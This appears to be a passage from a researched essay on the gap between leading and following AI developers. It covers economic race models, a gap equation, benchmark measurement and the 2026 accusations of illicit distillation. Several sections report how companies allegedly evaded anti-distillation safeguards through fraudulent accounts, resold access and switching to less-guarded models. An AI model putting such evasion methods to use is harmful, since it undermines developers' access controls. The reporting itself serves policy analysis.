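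All this holds only if second place is worth less than the cost of the race. If research is profitable for both firms regardless of who leads, no lead can drive one of them out. The Soviet Union kept working on an atomic bomb after August 1945 because a bomb was worth having even if another country had it first. An AI company that is six months behind can still sell its models, and a government may fund it for strategic reasons. Discouragement might therefore reduce the number of private companies in the race, but it is a poor reason to expect a rival state to drop out.

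### How hard the leader and the follower work

A follower that does not quit may still slow down. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that without uncertainty, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added luck to the race. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes.

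In his doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) solved a tug-of-war version, in which the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead. A firm that doubles its effort doubles its chance of completing a stage in the next moment, but its costs quadruple. The table shows the solution, with effort measured relative to each firm's effort when they are level. The last column follows from the odds at each stage, if a firm needs a lead of five stages or more to win.

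| Leader's lead in stages | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader completes the next stage first | Leader wins the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 80% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 89% | over 99% |

A lead of one stage gives the leader an 80 percent chance of winning, mainly because the follower halves its effort. When the gap is two stages, both firms reduce their effort, but the follower reduces it much more. Vickers similarly found that in a race with a fixed finishing line, a firm with one stage left wins about 80 percent of the time against a firm with two left.

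Laboratory experiments only partly bear this out. Zizzo (2001), in *Racing with uncertainty*, had people play the game from Harris and Vickers's 1987 paper. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a version of the step-by-step race. As the theory predicts, players put in the most effort when level, leaders put in less, and followers the least. This game was simpler, since the only uncertainty was what the other player would choose. The safest conclusion is that people try harder in close races, and that real followers may be harder to discourage than the models suggest.

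### Whether the leader wins the next race too

AI developers compete over successive generations of models rather than for a single patent, and whoever wins one round starts the next in a better position. Vickers studied a series of innovations in which two firms bid for each new technology and the winner becomes the more advanced firm, even if it was behind.

A firm will bid up to the difference between what it earns if it wins and what it earns if it loses. Suppose, leaving later rounds aside, that if the leader wins, it earns 10 and the follower earns nothing, while if the follower wins, it earns 6 and the old leader earns 3. The leader will bid up to 7 and the follower up to 6, so the leader wins. Now suppose that a win for the follower would instead earn it 7 and leave the old leader with 5. The leader will bid only up to 5 and the follower up to 7, so the follower takes the lead. In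 general, the leader wins when the two firms would earn more in total if the leader extended its lead than if the follower overtook it.

Vickers found that the outcome depends on how the two firms compete for customers. If they undercut each other's prices, the firm with lower costs wins every round and becomes increasingly dominant. If competition is less intense and each innovation is modest, the firm that is behind can win every round, so the lead alternates between them indefinitely.

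Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, replaced the bidding with continuous effort and uncertain progress and found a similar rule: the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the two firms' combined payoff (their profits minus the cost of their efforts). For instance, if both firms can reduce their efforts once one is far ahead, the saving tends to widen the gap. In some of their simulations, the follower works harder than the leader even though every other effect favors the leader.

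The choice of research direction can also widen a gap. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with fixed budgets that choose between two lines of research. If they choose the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The follower therefore has a reason to try something different, even if it is less promising, while the leader wants to match the follower. When one line is slightly better and the leader is far enough ahead, the leader chooses the better line more often than the follower does, and the gap tends to grow. Cabral doubts that this result applies to races with more than two firms.

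AI followers often do the opposite and take the path that the leader has shown to work, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1. They would gain nothing from this in Cabral's model, because the follower cannot learn from the leader. Learning from the leader may be the main reason that AI followers stay close, but most classic patent-race models leave it out.

### A gap equation with copying

The equation in this part is this text's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Capability is measured in months of normal frontier progress, so the leader's speed is 1: it gains one month of capability every month. The follower's speed is

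c + dG

where c is the speed it would reach through its own research, G is the gap in months, and d is the rate of copying. The term dG means d times G. Copying rises with the gap because a follower that is far behind has more to learn from the leader than one that is nearly level. The gap then changes at the rate

1 − (c + dG) = (1 − c) − dG

and it stops changing when G = (1 − c)/d. With c = 0.5 and d = 0.1, that is 5 months.

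The gap returns to this level whether it starts above or below it. A follower 12 months behind moves at a speed of 1.7 and gains on the leader, while one 2 months behind moves at 0.7 and falls further behind. Any departure from the settled gap halves in about seven months (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by d), so a gap of 12 months would shrink to about 8.5 in that time.

At the settled gap, the follower keeps pace with the leader but stays five months behind. Half its progress comes from its own research and half from copying. As long as c is below 1, the lead lasts despite constant leakage, because the follower has less to copy as it draws closer and so cannot overtake. If the follower's own research is as fast as the leader's (c = 1), the settled gap is zero.

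You can't tell from the size of a gap how much of the follower's progress is its own. A seven-month gap fits both a follower with c = 0.3 and d = 0.1 and one with c = 0.65 and d = 0.05. The two followers would look the same while the leader kept going, but they would behave very differently if the leader stopped.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. All the labs then work from one shared frontier and none can get ahead. This corresponds to an infinite d in the gap equation. Gan notes that, in practice, labs release findings late and keep some of their research private.

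A lead may also speed up the leader, for example through recursive self-improvement. Suppose each month of lead adds r to the leader's speed, making it 1 + rG. The gap then settles at (1 − c)/(d − r) if d is greater than r. With c = 0.5 and d = 0.1 as before, it settles at 10 months if r is 0.05 and at 25 months if r is 0.08. When r reaches 0.1, copying only cancels out the extra speed the leader gets from its lead, and the gap widens by half a month every month. If r is above 0.1, the gap widens at an increasing rate. Small changes in r or d matter so much near this threshold that we could not tell from rough estimates of either whether a lead will last.

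If AI instead speeds up everyone's research equally, doubling both the leader's speed and c while d stays the same, the settled gap doubles to 10 months of progress at the old speed. The leader now covers that distance in five months, so the follower is still five months behind, but the difference between what the two can do is twice as large.

The equation holds c fixed, although the patent-race models imply that a follower may work harder when it is close and less hard when it is far behind. It also treats research and copying as separate, although a follower needs skilled researchers to use what it copies. Kassab and Xie built this dependence into their experiment by letting players gain from each other's research only in rounds when both invested. A gain in one round made players invest more in the next. The rate d can also change, because a leader can restrict access to its models. With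 more than two developers, followers can copy one another and the leader can copy them. The equation also reduces capability to one number and ignores safety and limits on compute.

### Why near-equals trade places

Capability grows smoothly in the gap equation, but public models improve in jumps, with each new release. Suppose company A's best public model is one month ahead of company B's, and each release advances that company's best model by three months of progress. B's next release puts B two months ahead, and A's next release puts A one month ahead again. The lead changes with every release as long as the companies take turns.

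The public lead can change hands even if one company is always ahead in the laboratory. Suppose company A's research stays exactly one month ahead of company B's, each company releases its best model every three months, and B's releases come two months after A's. When B releases a model, it is one month behind A's internal work, but A's public model is two months behind, so B takes the lead by a month. A month later, A releases again and moves two months ahead. The public lead therefore changes hands twice every three months.

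If the gap is seven months and each release still adds three, the follower's release cuts the gap to four months and the leader's next release restores it to seven, so the same side stays in front. A gap smaller than the gain from a typical release is therefore enough to explain a lead that changes hands repeatedly. That fits Epoch AI's index, where American companies took the top place from one another while Chinese developers stayed behind.

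Secrecy makes the true gap harder to see. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that choose how fast to develop, up to the same maximum speed. Neither can copy the other, so the gap stays constant if both go at full speed. If public releases lag behind internal progress, a firm that breaks away from joint restraint can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. In the 1983 model, a similar lag helped the follower, which could catch up unseen. Two companies with equally capable public models may therefore be some way apart in their internal progress, with either one ahead.

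## How far apart AI developers are

Outsiders can measure only the models that developers let them test. Epoch AI finds Chinese models several months behind American ones, while Stanford's AI Index describes the gap as effectively closed. Much of the disagreement arises because they measure the gap in different units.

### From test scores to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one score, even though few models have taken every test in it. As scaling01 explains, the method assigns each benchmark two numbers: a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope s, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. In the simplest version, a model with capability C should score

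1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

With an invented difficulty (D) of 150 and slope (s) of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50 percent and a model with a capability of 160 scores 73 percent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results at once.

To turn these scores into months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day and finds the last date when the best American model was no better. Scores within one point count as equal. Epoch AI repeats this for every day and averages the gaps.

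The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 157.33 on its index. The first American model to pass that score was GPT-5.4 Pro, which raised the American record from 156.22 to 158.55 on March 5. Kimi K3 was therefore 133 days, or 4.4 months, behind. Comparing scores in July gives the same result. Claude Fable 5, the American leader that month, scored 162.48, which was 5.15 points above Kimi K3, and the index takes 4.4 months to rise that much at its average rate of 14 points a year.

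### The American lead over China

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the leading US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The widest gap was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The narrowest was four months, probably between OpenAI's first reasoning models and DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025.

That minimum depends on scores that Epoch AI has since revised. In its summer 2026 list, R1 scores three points above o1-mini and three below the full o1, which came out 34 days before R1. Under the same rule, the gap at R1's release would now be about one month.

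Applied to the 2026 scores, the rule puts Kimi K2.5 at 5.7 months behind when it was released in January, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max at 5.2 months behind in May, and Kimi K3 at 4.4 months behind in July. Between a follower's releases the gap grows by a day each day, so it was over seven months just before Kimi K3 came out.

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23. In a comment on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), StanislavKrym gave its Epoch score as 162 and noted that GPT-5.5 Pro had first beaten that score on April 23, six months earlier. But Fable 5 took the American record in June with 162.48, less than a point above the previous record. That score is also within a point of Kimi K3.1 Pro's, so Epoch AI's one-point tolerance would make the gap four and a half months at most.

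Abu Baker cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as evidence that China was further behind than one to three months. He concluded that the American labs could slow down for a month without losing the lead. A one-month slowdown looks safe on Epoch AI's figures, but some other indexes show a much smaller lead.

Only two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, held the lead in the summer of 2026. On Epoch AI's list, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was ahead of the best public models from Google (154.6), Meta (154.3) and xAI (153.9). If OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped development in late July, the best public model from the remaining developers would have been Chinese. By October, Google was level with OpenAI again on at least one index.

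### Why Stanford found near-parity

Stanford HAI reports that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025, but its own chart offers little support for this. For February 2025, the chart shows the Chinese model R1 at 1,400 points, slightly behind the American model o1 at 1,405.

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI describes this 39-point difference as a 2.7 percent lead. The percentage means very little, because only the difference between two ratings affects the predicted votes. If every model's rating were 1,000 points higher, voters would still prefer the American model about 56 times in 100, but the lead would fall to 1.6 percent.

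Converting the points to months brings the two sources much closer to agreement. The best American rating rose by 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a 39-point lead equals about five months, which is close to the estimate from Epoch AI's scores for early 2026.

The Stanford figures and Epoch AI's index measure different things. The Stanford figures come from users' votes on the site Arena, and a weaker model may answer an everyday question just as well. Epoch AI's index includes research-level mathematics, where the best models stand out more.

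### The dispute over Kimi K3

In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called K3 a true frontier model and expected it to be the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its Intelligence Index.

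scaling01 objected to the choice of tests. Vision and agent tasks made up 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or long documents. Agent tasks and short coding problems also make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Both sides had a point: Kimi K3 was near the frontier in coding and well behind it in mathematics.

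The choice of index affected the forecasts even more. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never did on Epoch AI's. On the Epoch trend, a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview's estimated 161 points in March 2027, with a 90 percent range starting in late December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 in October 2026. The comparison is rough, since Epoch AI's revisions had raised Fable 5 by about two points and would probably have raised Mythos Preview too. Even so, the eleven-month forward gap was probably too long.

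The indexes again ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro differently. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all had 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 was higher, at 58. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was seven points below GPT-6 Astra, or six months of progress at the usual rate.

### Open-weight and closed models

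Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so people often use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between the countries. But the two gaps can differ. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of three months, less than half the lag it found for China. One likely reason is that Meta, an American company, built some of the best open models of 2023 and 2024.

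By May 2026 the average gap for the year so far was four months. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If Epoch AI had required the open model to score higher outright, the gap would have been six months.

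Raschka (2026) used a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open model, he counted the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access to it on October 23, 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December.

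It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index falling from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in mid-2026, but Epoch AI's averages rose slightly, from three months to four.

Estimates of a single model's lag can differ by a factor of two. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. yaroslavvb matches it to GPT-5.4, which makes it 3.4 months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Epoch AI's scores put it nearly seven months behind.

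In cybersecurity the lag is longer than Raschka's overall figure. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, based on tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in October 2026, based on Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. A single test can give a very different impression. For example, GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

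### First place among American developers

The table uses Epoch AI's scores from the summer of 2026 and lists each model that took first place from another company. The last column shows how many days passed before a different company took first place.

| Date | Model | Company | Score | Days the company stayed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | 352 |
| February 29, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 40 |
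| April 9, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 72 |
| June 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 84 |
| September 12, 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 200 |
| March 31, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 16 |
| April 16, 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 216 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 23 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 180 |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | – |

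First place changed hands nine times in 39 months, but OpenAI held it for 1,020 of the 1,183 days before Fable 5 (86 percent), and no rival kept it for as long as three months. Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5 each took the lead by less than a point, well within the margin of error. The leader also depends on the measure. In March 2026, OpenAI was first on this index, but Arena's voters ranked it fourth.

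The lead kept changing hands in the autumn. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took turns at the top in September and October, while Chinese companies released little of note. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, raised the Epoch record to 169. Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 on November 9, and on November 17 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score.

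The five-point jump from Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is about four months of progress at the usual rate, yet OpenAI matched it with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. OpenAI could not have done that much research in eight days, so Astra must have been nearly finished when Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

### What distorts the figures

All these estimates compare release dates, but developers have working models before they release them. If the leader holds a model back for L months and the follower holds one back for F months, then

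true gap = measured gap + L − F

According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, though perhaps not to the final version. The public got a comparable model about three and a half months later, on June 9, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. If a Chinese rival held its own model back for one month, the true gap between the two companies would be about two and a half months longer than the gap between their public releases. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays for most models, and if a follower delays its releases for longer than the leader does, the true gap is shorter than the one between releases.

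Safety restrictions can also make the leader look weaker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the system can pass it to the older Opus 4.8. This happened on about 8 percent of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. CAISI avoided much of this problem by testing American models with their outer layer of safeguards turned off.

Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. CAISI found the same pattern in programming. On a well-known public benchmark, GLM-5.2 solved 75 percent of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On CAISI's own unpublished test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 78 percent. The tests differ in other ways, so training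 to the test may not explain the whole difference. Still, a ranking based only on public benchmarks would have hidden most of the American lead.

Arena has a similar weakness. Research by Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, found that training a model on extra data from Arena-style comparisons can raise its results on tests derived from the site. Companies may also be able to test several versions of a model privately and list only the best.

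Easy tests also hide gaps between models, because strong models all score near the maximum. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. To avoid this problem, SemiAnalysis compares each period's models on benchmarks that were hard at the time.

Even a perfect average would not show how much the gap between models varies by task. Open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, but scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Researchers use such code to run their experiments faster, so a developer that is months behind overall may be at the frontier in a skill that helps it catch up.

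## How followers copy the leader

Followers stay within a few months of the leader partly by learning from it. They read its papers, watch what its products can do, download any weights it publishes, hire its staff and sometimes steal from it. They also train their own models on the answers its models give. In 2026, American developers and officials accused Chinese companies of doing this on an enormous scale.

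### Papers, demonstrations and open weights

Followers can learn a method from a research paper, but they still have to build the product. Google published its transformer paper in 2017. OpenAI released its first language model based on the transformer a year later, and ChatGPT in late 2022. A developer can stop rivals from learning its methods this way by keeping them secret, as OpenAI did with o1, but it may want rivals to have some of them. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's techniques for making AI systems more reliable.

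A demonstration reveals much less, but no company can hide it while selling the product. Arbel and Tokson note that researchers had long suspected models would do better if they used more computation for each answer. Once o1 confirmed this, rivals could invest in the idea with much less fear of wasting money.

Even a restricted release can alert rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but it announced what the model could do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who responded that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

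A developer that publishes a model's weights immediately and permanently gives its competitors the whole model. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private, so followers gain little from the most advanced models this way. By May 2026 Anthropic thought Chinese companies were also starting to keep their best models private.

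### Staff and theft

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce most non-compete agreements, so a company can forbid departing employees from taking documents but usually can't stop them from joining a rival. tilmanr and Schaeffer list researchers returning to China among the ways American know-how reaches Chinese developers. They also mention that Chinese companies buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks for training AI.

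A follower can steal the weights of a model that the leader has not released. It would immediately have the leader's best work, but it would need many chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it.

Three confirmed cases were less serious, since nobody involved got the weights of a frontier model. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, someone posted them online. Earlier that year, a hacker read internal OpenAI messages about its technology but did not reach the systems where the company built its models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

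That may owe more to luck than to good security. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) described five levels of protection, from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson judged that security at American AI companies was often too weak to keep out sophisticated state-backed hackers, and that some breaches may have gone unnoticed. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods. President Donald Trump has ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

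Larger models are harder to steal because they take longer to copy. A model with three trillion parameters takes up three terabytes at one byte per parameter. If the computers holding it could send out only one megabyte per second (a hypothetical limit), copying it would take about five weeks, and the company might notice. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data in this way.

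### How distillation works

An AI company sells answers that its rivals can use to train their own models, so they can copy its work without the spies the Soviet Union needed to copy the American bomb. The company could prevent this by closing its service, but it would lose the income that helps pay for its next model.

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks and saves the responses. The developer then trains its own model, called the student, to respond more like the stronger model, called the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" when a company does it covertly, on a large scale and without permission.

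The most valuable responses include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. A student trained only on the final answer to a hard problem has to work out the steps itself. Some American developers therefore hide the full reasoning. Anthropic, for example, shows users a summary.

A follower can also use the teacher model to do part of its own research and development. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Z.ai used Claude to write practice tasks, grade its models' output and filter training data, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software and research new model designs.

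A student model trained by distillation can come close to its teacher on the tasks it is trained on, but imitation alone does little to help it surpass the teacher. Distillation does not transfer the teacher's weights or the methods used to build the teacher.

### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (TechInformed). The same month, OpenAI told members of the House committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was trying to distill American models by new, disguised methods (Defense One, 2026). Google described a much smaller attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini (Lawfare).

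By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies. The table shows its figures for five of them. The daily averages are calculated from the totals, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
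| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a service that resold access to American models through a shell company. It also said Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training.

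These claims come from a competitor, and outsiders cannot check the counts. Not every exchange became training data, because in some of them Claude was grading answers or serving customers. But even if only a tenth of Alibaba's exchanges went into training, that would still be 15 million examples.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged in July that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). If Moonshot used the results in Kimi K3, it did so within only 37 days of Fable 5's release. Anthropic's September report gives the allegation limited support, because Moonshot sent the vast majority of its requests in the report's ten-day sample to the older Opus models.

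OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on September 30, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). A month later, Reuters reported that two October releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro and a DeepSeek model, had benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra (*DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, carried in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). OpenAI had released Astra only in September.

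### The replies and Washington's response

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its article. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

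In September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic agrees that it can be legitimate. The dispute is about whether companies used fake accounts and stolen credentials to get around a ban on access.

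The US government began to act on April 22, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require the government to assess these attacks and list the companies responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them. The next day, in a White House memorandum, Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes both the bill and the memorandum. Anthropic asked Congress to make clear that such attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law leaves some doubt.

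In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency jointly warned that distillation was "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) since late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

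### How much capability distillation transfers

The agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese strategy, but Kratsios had written in April that the copiers could not reproduce the full abilities of American models and instead made similar ones to sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a company can rely heavily on distillation even if it only partly reproduces a model's abilities.

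Anthropic says its distillation experiments produced large gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It also found that distillation could help a student model gain dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. The teacher model's safeguards did not carry over to the student. Anthropic has an interest in showing that distillation is harmful, but it is one of the few organizations that can test it on a frontier model.

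Some of the evidence of distillation that outsiders cite is weak. Arbel and Tokson mention that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and told GPT-4's jokes. Deliberate distillation could explain this, but so could training on web pages, since the internet is full of ChatGPT's answers. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would like to see a statistical test to detect distillation by comparing two models' outputs.

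A better test is what happens to followers when distillation becomes harder. Anthropic tightened its defenses during 2026. It tries to identify the company behind a group of suspicious accounts, blocks requests that look like attempts at distillation, and can require users to prove their identity.

At first, the copying seems to have shifted to other models. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distill Fable 5's cybersecurity skills before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. GLM-5.3 later beat Fable 5 on the CyberGym test. The reported distillation of GPT-6 Astra also came after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). One company's safeguards do little to stop copying if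 a rival sells access to an equally good model with weaker safeguards.

By late November there were signs of a slowdown. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. One anonymous person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). However, very large models are often late for other reasons. On November 23 Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it said matched models about three to four times its size.

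In October, DeepSeek researchers reportedly estimated that their lag behind the best American models could grow from between three and six months to nine months if they lost all access to distillation (The News International, *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*, 2026). In the gap equation, the settled gap is inversely proportional to the copying rate, so this would mean that distillation accounts for between one third and two thirds of DeepSeek's copying. The estimate is secondhand, and it does not show how fast DeepSeek would progress without copying at all.

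### Whether followers depend on the leader

*America First*, an essay posted on Substack after Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, points to a tension between the common claims that Chinese developers keep up by copying public American models and that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress follows American releases, slower American releases would slow both countries, even without a treaty. The essay admits that this is speculation and calls for a measure of how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models.

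Even a follower that depends on the leader would not slow down immediately. If the American companies had stopped releasing models on the day Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot would still have had about four months of American progress to learn from. It would not have had to rely on its own research until it caught up.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is a partial test of how far such research can go. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Neither Anthropic nor the three American agencies named ByteDance in their September accusations. Yet ByteDance built Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the Chinese model that trailed the American leader on Arena by about five months in March 2026.

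So a Chinese company can apparently stay close without distilling American models itself. But ByteDance is much richer than Moonshot or Z.ai, and a model can rate well on Arena and still be weak on harder tasks. ByteDance could also have learned from American models indirectly, by studying the open-weight models of Chinese rivals that did distill them.

*America First* points out that Chinese developers have also invented techniques that American companies use. DeepSeek published two of the best known in 2024. Multi-head latent attention compresses the information a model stores about the text it has already read, so the model needs less memory. Group relative policy optimization trains a model by having it attempt the same problem several times and learn from the attempts that score above the group's average. It doesn't need a second model to predict how well each attempt will do.

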